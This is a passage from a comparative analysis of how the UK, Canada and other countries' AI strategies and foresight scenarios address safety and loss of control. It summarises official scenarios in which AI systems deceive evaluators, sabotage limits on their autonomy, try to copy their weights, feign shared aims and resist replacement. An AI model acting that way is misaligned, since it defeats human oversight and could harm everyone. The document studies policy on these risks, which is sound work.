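Ratings also varied with the kind of document. Ethiopia's strategy scored "Med-High" on safety, but its leaders' speeches scored "Low". Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026 that "our slumber worries me more than AI". Officials drafting a strategy may feel obliged to include a chapter on risk, while politicians can leave it out of a speech.

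### Fifty-six strategies in four clusters

*How countries write their AI futures* (Antoine and Chalmers, LSE Business Review, May 2026) covers far more countries in much less depth. It scores the latest strategy of each of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The strategies come from x.Machina, a policy database that Antoine and Chalmers co-founded. The paper scores the texts by content instead of keywords, so two governments can get similar results despite using different vocabulary.

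They then built two summary measures. "Governance orientation" is the balance between language about ethics and regulation and language about growth and innovation. "Functional emphasis" is the weight given to practical delivery, including growth, innovation, public services and data infrastructure. Grouping the countries by their full profiles produced four clusters.

| Cluster | Of the six countries compared here | Some other members |
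|---|---|---|
| Balanced (Ethics + Regulation) | Canada, South Korea | France, Germany, Saudi Arabia |
| Growth-oriented (Climate + Data) | United Kingdom, United States | Brazil, Ethiopia, Sweden |
| Balanced (Economic + Public) | China, Japan | Estonia, India, Singapore |
| Low-salience (Ethics + Regulation) | None | Finland, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

Antoine and Chalmers conclude that the usual division into American, European and Chinese models is a poor guide to what governments write. EU members fall into different clusters, and China is in the same cluster as India and Japan. This is a reason not to guess a country's priorities from its alliances.

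The clusters reveal much less about safety, because none of the eight themes covers it. A paragraph about AI systems evading their operators' control would probably raise a country's score for ethics or regulation, and so would one about biased hiring software. Clustering also measures how much drafters write about a theme, not their reasons for writing about it. A plan for safety audits would look much the same whether the drafters wanted to protect patients or reassure investors. And one page on loss of control in a long strategy would barely change the country's profile, even if it gave an official body a serious duty.

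The governance measure sets ethics and regulation against growth and innovation, so a government that writes a great deal about both can score close to one that writes little about either. The delivery measure partly separates two such governments, but growth and innovation count towards it too.

Earlier clustering had similar gaps. Brookings' *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* rated 34 strategies high, medium or low on six attributes. The United States rated high on all six and Canada rated low on all six. One attribute, AI governance, combined security, regulation, social inequality, risks and intellectual property, according to QUT's *The quest for national AI success across the globe*, which summarizes the same team's work.

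Analysts would need to use judgement even with better software. Leam (2026) reports in *AI archetypes for policy analysis* that Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle tried four ways of using language models to read 63 United Nations texts and found no technical criterion for choosing among them. People still had to interpret the results, even when the process was fully automated.

A country's score can depend as much on the choice of document as on the method. Antoine and Chalmers placed the United States on their map using its 2025 Action Plan, and they note that the shorter legislative recommendations of March 2026 would put it elsewhere. Results from the cost test and the loss-of-control scale also depend on the document chosen, so a score for "the United States" means little without the document's title and date.

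## United Kingdom: official scenarios that include loss of control

In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT launched, GO-Science began asking experts what the most advanced AI systems might be able to do by 2030. More than 50 people contributed between April and September, "often with unreasonable deadlines", according to the resulting report, *Future risks of frontier AI*. They were preparing for the AI Safety Summit, which Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, announced in June and hosted at Bletchley Park in November. A government taskforce was already studying frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The National AI Strategy of 2021 had also promised to take seriously the long-term risk from an AI with general human abilities and aims that conflicted with ours. The government's concern about loss of control therefore predated GO-Science's work, which could develop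 it further.

### From 32 futures to five

GO-Science wanted five scenarios for AI instead of the usual four. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes the method. Staff listed 27 factors that seemed both important and hard to predict, then grouped them into five axes: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. They wrote two extreme outcomes for 2030 on each axis, which gave 32 possible combinations.

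To narrow down the 32 possible worlds, the staff used morphological analysis, a technique for problems with many connected parts. Analysts check whether each pair of outcomes from different axes could occur together, so they don't have to judge 32 whole worlds. Five axes with two outcomes each produce 40 such pairs, and each pair occurs in eight worlds, so one impossible pair rules out eight worlds. Experts then voted on the 13 worlds that remained, which helped GO-Science choose five that were diverse and interesting. Finally, the staff scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every axis and wrote a narrative for it, restoring the detail that the two-way split had removed.

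The method prevents incoherent scenarios better than a brainstorm would. After implausible worlds were ruled out, the experts chose five for variety rather than likelihood. The staff also acknowledge that they worked quickly to meet the summit's timetable and may have missed evidence or perspectives.

Two of the five scenarios concerned loss of control. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", open source developers release autonomous agents in the late 2020s. The agents pursue their assigned goals so single-mindedly that some pirate software and hijack other people's data and computing power. In "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", a large company launches a system it calls artificial general intelligence. The system passes every agreed check, but the evaluators can't tell whether it is behaving well or has noticed that they are testing it. Some researchers fear it could improve its own code without permission.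 GO-Science also raised the passive form of loss of control, asking how a society that depended on such a system could pause it. Some experts thought this scenario implausible by 2030, while others thought it plausible enough to plan for.

GO-Science deliberately left any largely favourable future out of the five scenarios because most of the experts thought good outcomes would need government action, which the scenarios were meant to exclude. It described the benefits in a separate vision of a positive future. It also commissioned workshops in which 32 members of the public discussed the scenarios. They agreed that safety mattered more than other factors such as capability, although the group was too small to represent the country and found risks easier to picture than benefits.

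### Publication after the event

The full report is dated January 2024, but GO-Science published it on 28 April 2025, according to *Government Office for Science published AI 2030 Scenarios report*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation. By then, almost 18 months had passed since the summit, and Labour had replaced the Conservatives in government. In her foreword to the 2026 edition, Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, writes that GO-Science developed the scenarios in 2023 and published them in April 2025, but she doesn't explain the delay.

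The report may have been delayed because officials, its main audience, could read it before publication, and because the change of government in July 2024 slowed its release. The delay matters less than it seems, because the government had already told the public about the five scenarios in the October 2023 paper, which is probably why Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* dates the first set to 2023. But outside experts did not get the full method and narratives until some of the technical evidence was a year and a half old.

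### The 2026 scenarios

On 15 June 2026 the Government Office for Science published a replacement, written with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Officials from 13 departments and agencies, including the Treasury, the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence, took part in the workshops. The staff kept the method and rewrote all the evidence. Peer reviewers had objected to treating AI adoption and labour displacement as one question, so the staff split them, which brought the number of uncertainties to six.

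The scores run from 1 to 5 and cover the plausible range for 2030, so a 1 for capability still means systems well beyond those of 2026. A high score can describe a bad outcome, such as a 5 for labour displacement, which means that AI replaces large numbers of workers.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
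| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores come from the narratives, but the staff give Slow Burn a 2 for access in an annex on what changed since the first edition, so the scoring is not perfectly consistent.

GO-Science again left out any response by the British government and did not estimate how likely each scenario is, so departments have to decide for themselves how much to spend on preparing for Take-Off, the worst of the five.

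### Take-Off and Augmented Growth

In Take-Off, AI systems begin to automate the research that improves AI, and progress accelerates. From 2029 the leading systems outperform human experts at almost every cognitive task. The US government has drawn the leading American companies into a public-private partnership. Britain and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance get limited access to the best systems several months after the US government does, and the public gets access several months after that. China has nationalised its AI sector and is close behind. Tension is comparable to that of the Cold War, and states take reckless decisions because even a small lead could leave a rival defenceless against cyberattack.

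Under this pressure, operators give the leading system control of critical systems and dismiss safety concerns. During training, it has acquired unintended goals, including resisting human control and gaining influence. It quietly sabotages work that might limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy its weights, the numbers that make up the model, to an outside server. The operators are not alarmed enough to act because the incidents look isolated, the fixes seem to work, and the system's reasoning has become too opaque to check.

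People are also giving up control voluntarily. Managers nominally approve the big decisions but almost always rubber-stamp recommendations they struggle to understand, which gives the system more room to pursue its own aims. Take-Off therefore combines the active and passive versions of loss of control, and shows how each could reinforce the other. Economic growth also reaches the levels of the post-war boom, and stopping would mean giving that up. In the outlook to 2040, the system could turn to cyberattacks, disrupt infrastructure or persuade powerful people to help it, and in the most extreme case could threaten humanity's existence.

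Augmented Growth has the same adoption score as Take-Off but differs on every other axis, most sharply on security and cooperation. By 2030 AI can do most tasks a remote worker could, but custom, law and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most decisions. Unemployment stays stable and real wages rise. Dangerous incidents earlier in the decade have frightened governments and developers into serious work on safety. Allies, including the EU and the Five Eyes, have agreed common standards for the most capable systems, although compliance is hard to check and many suspect some countries are cheating.

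Britain belongs to the Five Eyes, so it must have agreed to those standards. This fits poorly with the rule that no scenario includes British government policy. GO-Science could reply that the standards are a background condition, like American or Chinese government actions. But an official who uses Augmented Growth to test a proposal for international standards will find that the scenario already includes them. The staff had warned of this problem in their first report, where they argued that favourable futures depend on policy.

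We can't conclude from the pair that the arms race causes the loss of control, because the two scenarios differ in capability as well as cooperation. In Transformation Economy, cooperation is as poor as in Take-Off, but security scores 4. In Open Frontier, AI progress has slowed, yet operators occasionally lose control of systems that gather resources, coordinate many copies of themselves and evade shutdown. GO-Science evidently does not think that loss of control requires superhuman machines. I find this the most useful idea in the 2026 set for officials, because it gives them a reason to prepare even if they think Take-Off is science fiction.

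### The finding on existential harm

In October 2023 the UK government wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from frontier AI that was misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled. It added that many experts thought this highly unlikely, because systems would have to outpace the measures against them, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off. GO-Science's longer scenarios report describes the debate in its introduction but does not include existential harm in its 12 key findings.

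By 2026, the warning that AI could cause existential harm was one of seven key findings. GO-Science said that significant harm could come even without dramatic gains in capability, through cyberattacks, dangerous scientific knowledge, systems operating outside human control, or human dependence on AI. In support, it wrote that there were no known methods for ensuring that models reliably follow their operators' intentions, and that investment in AI capabilities might be over 100 times the investment in alignment, the research into such methods. It expected systems with human-level ability, particularly in high-risk fields such as hacking, to arrive before robust solutions.

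The finding is still a statement of possibility, with the condition "without government intervention". The scenarios exclude British intervention by design, so it does not mean that GO-Science expects catastrophe under the policies that governments actually adopt. The main changes between 2023 and 2026 were in how prominently and in how much detail officials described the danger.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

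In the 2026 edition, the staff renamed the "Safety" uncertainty "Security". They describe this as one of several small changes made after peer review to make the titles clearer. They missed a few places, so "Safety" still appears in an explanation of the scoring and in the annex on changes.

The material under the two headings suggests that officials did not replace runaway AI with hackers and terrorists, though the new title alone might give that impression.

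| | "Safety" (first report) | "Security" (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | Controllability; alignment and bias; interpretability; use in new contexts; control over critical systems | Alignment; control; interpretability; malicious use |
| Worst outcome on the axis | Developers deploy systems before fully testing them; models are biased or harmful; AI runs some critical systems despite the risk | Systems often act in unintended ways and evade human control; malfunctions and malicious use are severe and widespread |
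| What alignment means | AI follows society's values | AI does what its operators intend |

The substance on loss of control became stronger. Evading human control was a topic under the old heading but was not in the definition of the old axis, and it is now part of the worst outcome. Take-Off is also more definite than Knife Edge, the scenario it mainly replaced. In Knife Edge, nobody knew whether the system was deceiving its evaluators, and GO-Science gave the scenario a safety score of 4 out of 5. In Take-Off, the reader learns that the system is deceiving everyone, and the score is 1.

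The treatment of bias and alignment also became weaker. The headings no longer include bias, which GO-Science named in the first report as a problem worth tackling in any future. Alignment now means obedience to the operator, so a system that faithfully carried out a harmful instruction would count as aligned. Malicious use, previously in the section on how people use AI, now comes under the same heading as alignment, which partly makes up for this.

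However, because the axis combines malicious use and control, a world with obedient systems and many criminals could get the same score as a world with disobedient systems and few criminals, even though the two would need different policies. The axis also doesn't measure whether people hand over decisions to systems that work as intended. In Transformation Economy, managers override AI less and less and human influence gradually erodes, but the security score is 4. An official who looked only at the scores would miss this erosion.

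The second change was to the mix of scenarios. GO-Science added Augmented Growth to give what it called a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. To keep the total at five, the staff merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into Take-Off, combining two frightening scenarios about highly capable systems. There is a good case for this, because a department also needs to test whether its plans would let the country benefit if AI goes well, and five grim scenarios might lead officials to ignore the exercise. But the staff had considered the same question for the first report and decided the other way. A balanced list can also lead readers to think that good and bad outcomes are equally likely, even though GO-Science gives no probabilities.

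### The institute's new name

The British government had made the same change from "safety" to "security" before. It created the AI Safety Institute from the frontier AI taskforce at the time of the 2023 summit. In February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference. Kyle said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or free speech.

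Both changes dropped bias and gave misuse more prominence. GO-Science made its change 16 months after the institute's, with a member of the institute's staff on the project team. The most likely explanation is that the scenario writers adopted what had become the government's standard word, though GO-Science credits only its peer reviewers.

Neither change removed loss of control from the institute's work. The government's November 2023 introduction to the institute listed it among the subjects of the institute's tests, and under its new name the institute helped write the 2026 scenarios that include loss of control. The word "security" may even protect the topic politically, because ministers who would rather not discuss "AI safety" are usually willing to fund security. But a minister asked about security may turn to familiar measures against foreign states and criminals and assume that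 they also cover loss of control.

### The strategy beside the scenarios

Britain's main AI strategy is the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote it at the government's request, and ministers committed to carrying out all 50 recommendations. Clifford proposed a twentyfold increase in the state's AI computing capacity by 2030, "AI Growth Zones" with faster planning permission for data centres, wider use of AI in public services, and a unit to give Britain a stake in leading AI companies. The stated aim is for Britain to make AI as well as use it. In 2025 the government followed the plan with an industrial strategy that includes a plan for digital technologies, and with a roadmap for computing capacity, both of which are also mainly about growth and capacity.

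In the Action Plan, Clifford recommended continued support for the institute and its research on testing models, and wanted the government to protect citizens from the most significant risks. But he also praised Britain's "pro-innovation" approach to regulation as an advantage over stricter countries and wanted to preserve it. Labour had promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the few companies that build the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 ministers had not introduced a bill to do so.

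The scenarios and the strategy overlap most on dependence on foreign AI. In Transformation Economy, two American companies supply most of the AI that people rely on, profits leave the country, and Britain has little leverage in trade negotiations. The Action Plan is meant to prevent roughly this future. GO-Science is as ready as ministers to treat dependence as a matter of competitiveness. In Take-Off, it describes Britain's loss of influence as a problem in its own right, alongside a deceptive AI controlling critical systems.

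The Action Plan aims for rapid adoption of AI, whereas in Take-Off, rapid adoption under competitive pressure gives a misaligned system its power. The two are compatible, since British hospitals and tax offices could adopt AI quickly without starting an arms race between the US and China. But a government that believed in Take-Off would want to decide in advance which critical systems AI should not control, and the Action Plan contains no such recommendation.

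The scenarios could have influenced the Action Plan, because officials had the first set a year before the plan appeared. The overlap of people also makes this plausible, since Clifford had been one of the Prime Minister's two representatives preparing the 2023 summit. But his role there also makes influence hard to prove, because he would have known the arguments about loss of control without reading any scenarios. The idea in the plan that most resembles the scenarios, the fear of dependence on foreign technology, was also common across Europe by 2025.

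### Evidence that departments used the scenarios

McLean writes that departments have used the first set of scenarios to stress-test policies, and the Government Office for Science reports that the scenarios are "in regular demand". Both statements come from the scenarios' producer, and neither includes the number of departments or a list of the policies tested.

The only detailed example of adapting the scenarios is from the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC). Its officials first took high AI capability as given, reasoning that advanced AI would exist and that the open question was how the health system would deploy it. They then chose three scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended them further into the future. Finally, they interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector to check whether the results were credible,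 coded the anonymised transcripts by theme, and revised the scenarios. The scenario names are from the 2026 set, so the department must have been working from it before publication.

This account is better evidence than McLean's general statement because two DHSC officials supplied it. It shows real use that took staff time, but it doesn't show influence on policy, since the case study ends with improved scenarios and mentions no policy that DHSC started, dropped or changed.

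It also shows how a concern can fade as it passes between offices. GO-Science's first question under "Security" is whether AI will remain controllable. DHSC redefined the heading as whether governance frameworks "can manage risk without constraining competitiveness", which drops controllability and adds competitiveness. DHSC's choice of scenarios had a similar effect. Because it assumed high capability, it left out Open Frontier, in which progress slows but rogue systems still cause service outages. Hospitals would want to rehearse for such outages. DHSC did keep Take-Off, which includes a deceptive AI, so its staff presumably discussed that possibility.

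The earlier evidence on foresight and personal contacts suggests that inviting so many departments to the workshops may matter more than the published text, but GO-Science offers no evidence either way.

### Results of the two tests

Both scenario reports score 3 on the scale for loss of control, since each develops the danger in a narrative. Both are short for government reports, at roughly 150 pages for the first and about 20,000 words for the second, and the topic recurs across several chapters in each. The 2026 edition merits its score more clearly. It explains that people could lose control by gradually handing over decisions, through a misaligned system that causes harm or manipulates powerful people, or through malfunctions in systems that run critical infrastructure.

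The Action Plan, a much shorter document, scores 0. In it, Clifford recommends supporting the institute, which gives a public body work to do, but he does not connect that work with loss of control. The government's 2023 introduction to the institute scores 4 because one passage makes loss of control a subject of the institute's tests. The plan that directs most of the money therefore has the lowest score in Britain, while a text about a specialist body has the highest. Someone who read only the national strategies would conclude that the British state had not thought about loss of control.

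The cost test is harder to apply to the scenarios because they contain no measures with reasons to examine. The existential-harm finding still belongs to the safety frame, since the harm would be just as bad if a British company had built the system. For the Action Plan, the result is "unclear", leaning towards competitiveness. Clifford gives protecting citizens as a reason for action on safety, but he also cites public trust and warns against blocking AI's potential. He doesn't say which aim should take priority if a safety rule drove a developer abroad.

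GO-Science came closest to asking that question in its first report, which listed the pace of change among the choices ministers would face. Faster development would bring benefits sooner, but many people wanted to slow down so that regulation could catch up. The report left the choice open, as a foresight office would. The 2026 edition describes the danger more explicitly and the race as more intense, but it no longer lists slowing down as a choice.

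## Canada: one exercise on social harms and another on national security

GO-Science covered social disruption and loss of control in one set of scenarios, whereas in Canada two groups studied them separately at almost the same time. In February 2025 Policy Horizons Canada, the federal foresight office, published ten insights about AI, most of which concern harm to ordinary people from flawed or intrusive products. The next month, the Privy Council Office co-hosted a workshop on AI and national security where officials discussed human extinction. Scenarios from both exercises came out in February 2026, and the government published a new national AI strategy in June.

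### Ten insights and a finding about trust

Policy Horizons staff reviewed the literature, spoke to officials across government and consulted experts, 38 of whom they name. For each insight they described the present situation, then possible futures, then the implications. Starting from the present keeps the futures close to problems that already exist. Much of the evidence dates from 2024, when the staff could still describe GPT-4 Turbo as the most powerful general-purpose model.

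One insight is that bias in AI may be permanent, because the data is biased and people disagree about what is fair. Another is that using AI to predict what individuals will do may never work well enough to justify the harm. The Dutch tax authority, for example, used a self-learning system to look for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly identified tens of thousands of families as owing large debts. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The staff also expected privacy to keep eroding, especially for children. Schools, apps and parents collect so much about them that a "data shadow" could follow them into adulthood and affect their chances of getting a job, credit or insurance.

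The insight most closely related to national security is about misuse of AI by non-state actors. Criminals and terrorists could use it to write malware, fly swarms of cheap drones or 3D-print weapon parts, and security agencies might be slower to adapt.

The third insight, that distrust could impede adoption, matters most for the later strategy. The staff cited surveys in which 63 per cent of Canadians were nervous about products that use AI, compared with 25 per cent of people in Japan. They argued that one serious failure could damage a whole industry, just as the Fukushima accident had reduced Canadian support for nuclear power. Certification, warranties and labels might help build trust. The evidence that distrust slows adoption is weaker. In a poll the staff also cite, the share of Canadians using AI rose from 25 to 30 per cent in a year while trust was falling. The staff also warned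 that people might trust some AI outputs too much.

### Landlords, insurers and a pizza coupon

The Policy Horizons Canada scenarios of February 2026 draw on twenty insights and are mostly comics, short stories and mock documents, several of them set in 2035. In "AI everywhere all at once", AI monitors people in schools, stations and shops. "Wired for connection" is about AI friends, partners and go-betweens. "Algorithms in the shadows" is about institutions that use unreliable AI, and "Automation's ripples and riptides" is about work.

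All four could come true together, so they are hardly scenarios in the usual sense. AI is widespread in each of them, and they differ mainly in which part of life they describe. Officials could not use them to test a policy against faster or slower progress in AI, as British officials can with the UK's scenarios. They are better at showing what it would be like to be subject to a bad AI system.

In one comic, a woman with good credit and a record of paying her rent on time has applied for 22 apartments and been instantly rejected every time. The comic shows the reasons to the reader but not to her. Her landlord uses a program called Landlord AI, which shares tenant data with other landlords. It deducted 10 points when a camera recorded an unknown man entering her apartment after midnight. The man was probably her brother, who looks after her son when she works nights. It deducted another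 25 for an "unauthorized occupant" after a camera showed a ball and a doll by the patio door. The screen has an "Override" button, but the rejection stands.

The other example is a letter from the privacy officer of the fictional Trust Me Auto Insurance, who promises a customer a refund of $8,634.74. Between 2025 and 2033 the company set premiums with a faulty AI system that used biometric data, travel records and information about customers' social relationships. The customer gets the refund only because of a class action, and the company is already exploring other algorithms.

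Both systems are unreliable, but more of the fault lies with the institutions that use them, which are held accountable years late or not at all. These are social harms rather than a loss of control, because the landlords and the insurer could switch the systems off at any time, as the insurer eventually did.

A few of the comics do show AI acting against its owner's wishes. A father asks his AI assistant to order pizza and look for a coupon, and it gets the coupon by handing over his biometric data. A student complains about a friend's posts, and the student's phone blocks the friend without asking. In a short story, a couple consider upgrading an AI companion called Ava, which asks whether it should have a say in being replaced. Similar behaviour in a much more capable system could lead to loss of control, but here the damage stays within a household, and the student can unblock the friend.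 The largest failure in the scenarios is a faulty update that stops more than a million robots around the world from working.

In about 40 pages of insights and a shorter set of scenarios, Policy Horizons staff do not discuss the possibility that people might be unable to correct or stop an AI system, so both documents score 0 on the scale for loss of control. The scenarios could arguably score 1 for passive loss of control, because people let AI agents make decisions for them and even governments can hardly avoid AI's influence. But the staff don't say whether people could take those decisions back. They mention extinction once, in the insight about trust, where they say that stories about AI as "an extinction-level threat" are one thing that could make people distrust it.

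### A workshop on superintelligence

The Privy Council Office held its workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the scenarios and the discussion. Both worked at CIGI at the time, and Cass-Beggs had previously run strategic foresight at the OECD. The opinions are their own, so the document has less official standing than a Policy Horizons report, even though an office at the centre of government co-hosted the workshop.

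The scenarios combine three uncertainties: how fast AI capabilities grow (five possibilities), whether people can control the systems (two), and how many developers are at the frontier (three). They cover five of the 30 possible combinations. Three of the five involve artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at most or all cognitive tasks.

| Scenario for 2030 | What happens | Main danger |
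|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | AI is barely more capable than in 2026, but its use spreads quickly | Criminals and terrorists misuse it |
| Precarious Precipice | AI beats people at many tasks and could suddenly improve much further | People gradually lose their influence over decisions |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more companies or states control superintelligent systems | War between them |
| Hyperpower | One company or state controls the only superintelligence | Permanent global tyranny |
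| Rogue ASI | Nobody can control the superintelligence | Human extinction |

In the Rogue ASI scenario, careful companies lose the race to reckless ones. The resulting system recruits people through jobs, threats or persuasion, and pretends to share human aims while it still needs them. Once its factories can build more factories, it removes humanity as an obstacle. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think a controllable superintelligence is much less realistic, but they included that scenario because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

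The workshop's organisers favoured extreme scenarios because they thought governments neglect them. They argue that even a 5 per cent chance of the AI systems in these scenarios arriving within five years would make it irresponsible not to plan, though they offer that figure as an illustration, not an estimate. The scenarios came from a background paper that participants received beforehand. The workshop therefore shows that Canadian security officials were willing to spend a day on loss of control, but not that they would have raised it themselves or thought it likely.

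The report's list of risks has six entries:

- attacks by malicious users of AI
- economic and military decline in countries that adopt AI too slowly
- the gradual displacement of people from decisions where adoption goes too far
- war between AI superpowers
- global tyranny by whoever controls AI
- an existential threat from loss of control to a rogue superintelligence

The second entry belongs to the competitiveness frame, while the third describes passive loss of control and the sixth describes active loss of control. Cass-Beggs and da Mota explain the tension between the second and third. A country that adopts too little AI falls behind, but one that adopts too much may hand over its decisions to AI. It may not be able to maintain a sensible level of adoption alone, because its competitors face the same pressure.

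This is part of their case for cooperation between rivals, including the United States and China. They want governments to prevent anyone from building human-level general AI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. A ban in one country would not protect its citizens from a system built in another. If the leading powers refuse to cooperate, other governments should prepare agreements that those powers could join later.

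Some participants in the discussion called a superintelligence under Chinese control "the worst thing that could possibly happen", and nobody identified a benefit. Several thought American control would be less threatening because the United States is Canada's ally. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed, some suggested hoping to be on the Americans' good side. A government that reasoned this way would have a motive to help the United States win the race to superintelligence, which makes a joint halt less likely.

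### Why the two exercises found different dangers

Policy Horizons staff ran two of the workshop's discussion groups 11 months before their own office published its scenarios, so the two teams knew of each other's work. None of the scenarios includes superintelligence. Policy Horizons staff may have thought that someone else was covering the subject, but they have not explained the choice.

The choice of people consulted partly explains the difference between the two exercises. Many of the experts named by Policy Horizons study law, privacy or the social effects of technology. The named experts also include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. Intelligence officers are more used to thinking about rare catastrophes. One workshop participant said that "tech people feel guilty, but intel people just engage with the risks".

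The two exercises also asked different questions. Policy Horizons asked where AI could bring the biggest and most unexpected disruptions to government, society and markets, while CIGI and the Privy Council Office asked what the next generation of AI would mean for national security. Policy Horizons' question could also have led to loss of control, but its method made that unlikely. Its staff began each insight with current evidence, and there is plenty about biased hiring tools and little about superintelligence. The CIGI and Privy Council Office workshop used controllability as one of its three variables, so half of its possible worlds contained uncontrollable AI before discussion began.

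Finally, Policy Horizons wrote for any official who uses AI or makes policy about it, and far more of those officials would find a comic about a landlord useful than a plan for shutting down the internet. The workshop was for people whose job is to prepare for worst-case scenarios. Each exercise suited its purpose, but a minister who read about only one would get a very incomplete picture of AI risk.

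### The public consultation

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the industry ministry, consulted the public from 1 to 31 October 2025. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), more than 11,300 participants gave over 64,600 answers to 26 questions. A task force of 28 people from industry, universities and other organisations also submitted 32 reports.

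Most of the questions were about research, adoption, investment and infrastructure. The three under the heading of safe AI and public trust were about making AI trusted or trustworthy. Respondents asked for independent audits, risk-based certification and disclosure of when organisations use AI. They worried about bias, privacy, lost jobs, foreign ownership and data centres' use of energy and water, and many wanted strict rules for generative AI. *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, a keyword analysis by the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, found that ethical harms were about as important to respondents as economic growth.

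Loss of control is not among the themes in the ministry's summary, but some respondents may have raised it. ISED used language models to sort the answers into themes, and people then checked the results. It cautions that the summary does not give a detailed view. A fear that only a few hundred people expressed could easily have ended up under "safety" or "regulation".

The sample was not representative, since people chose whether to take part, and more than a third of those who named their sector worked in technology. Scassa, a law professor and one of the experts Policy Horizons consulted, argues in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that short deadlines favour those with time and resources. According to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*, an open letter criticised the timetable and the number of industry figures on the task force, and led to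 a rival public consultation.

### "AI for All"

ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published under the title "AI for All" in June 2026, is the government's adopted plan. Its three aims of trust, opportunity and sovereignty all serve adoption. About 12 per cent of Canadian businesses use AI, and the government wants 60 per cent to do so by 2034. The strategy calls trust its "north star" and argues that people will not adopt technology they consider dangerous, a claim very close to the Policy Horizons finding.

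Several other concerns from the insights and the consultation reached the strategy. Ministers promise privacy and online safety laws with particular protection for children, action against deepfakes and AI-enabled election interference, and a certification scheme for trustworthy products. They also intend to stop companies from using personal data for "surveillance pricing", which is much like what the fictional insurer does. The strategy acknowledges that AI will make decisions about hiring and lending, and that biased algorithms can harm vulnerable people. But its list of actions does not include a right for someone like the rejected tenant to see and challenge the decision, although a new privacy law might provide one.

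The government's position largely omits Policy Horizons' doubts about AI adoption itself. Policy Horizons' staff had warned that AI might not fix Canada's weak productivity, that institutions could keep bad systems because of what they had already spent, and that trusting AI too much might harm people. The government expects adoption to support a 3 per cent gain in GDP and treats low trust as something to overcome.

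Of the workshop's concerns, the strategy includes falling behind and defence against cyberattack, but not limits on the most advanced systems or cooperation between rivals. Its main international project is the Sovereign Technology Alliance, which Canada and Germany launched in February 2026 for like-minded countries, partly to help them compete. Members would share computing infrastructure, research and safety standards, and depend less on the dominant foreign companies.

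It is hard to tell whether either exercise influenced the strategy. The strategy does not mention Policy Horizons or the workshop, and the idea that adoption depends on trust was too common by 2026 to be traced to one office. The consultation questions already assumed it. Policy Horizons may have had some influence through Olivier Blais, co-founder of an AI company, who was one of its experts and a member of the task force. The workshop report came out only four months before the strategy, but officials who attended the workshop had known its arguments for more than a year.

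### The two tests

The workshop report scores 3 on the scale for loss of control because a full scenario is about that danger, which recurs throughout a long text. The report also passes the cost test, because if a system might kill everyone, that is still a reason to delay it even when the delay means losing money or market share.

"AI for All" scores 0 over more than 10,000 words. The closest passage praises LawZero, a Montréal non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, for its work on systems that would oversee AI agents and keep increasingly capable AI "aligned with human interests". The document does not explain what might happen otherwise. It also promises $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to track emerging risks and test models. This would have earned a 4 if the document had named loss of control among those risks. It promises another $50 million for a programme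 for artists who use AI, and $500 million for regional support for adoption and commercialisation.

The result of the cost test varies by measure. Ministers describe deepfakes as a form of sexual violence, which would remain a reason to act even if acting reduced competitiveness. The case for testing and certifying AI rests mostly on trust, which is meant to increase adoption. The strategy says trust is "not a brake on innovation", so it never addresses what the government would do if a safety rule did slow companies down. For the strategy as a whole, the result is "unclear", leaning towards competitiveness.

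The government could fairly say that safety and adoption go together here, because people trust safer AI more. The two goals would diverge if the public had not noticed a danger, or feared one that officials thought exaggerated. The drafters report that half of Canadians see AI as a threat to humanity. They present this as part of a problem of low literacy and trust that holds back adoption, and do not consider whether the fear might be justified.

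## Japan: an expert survey that ranks technologies

In Canada, the organisers' choice of questions helped decide which dangers came up. That effect is easier to study in Japan, because NISTEP publishes its questionnaire. The institute had 43 staff and a budget of about 950 million yen in 2024 (Okamura, 2024, *Co-creating Desired Futures from Diverse Individual Values*). NISTEP opened in 1988 and inherited the survey, which the government had begun during what NISTEP calls Japan's "catch-up stage".

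### How experts rate a topic

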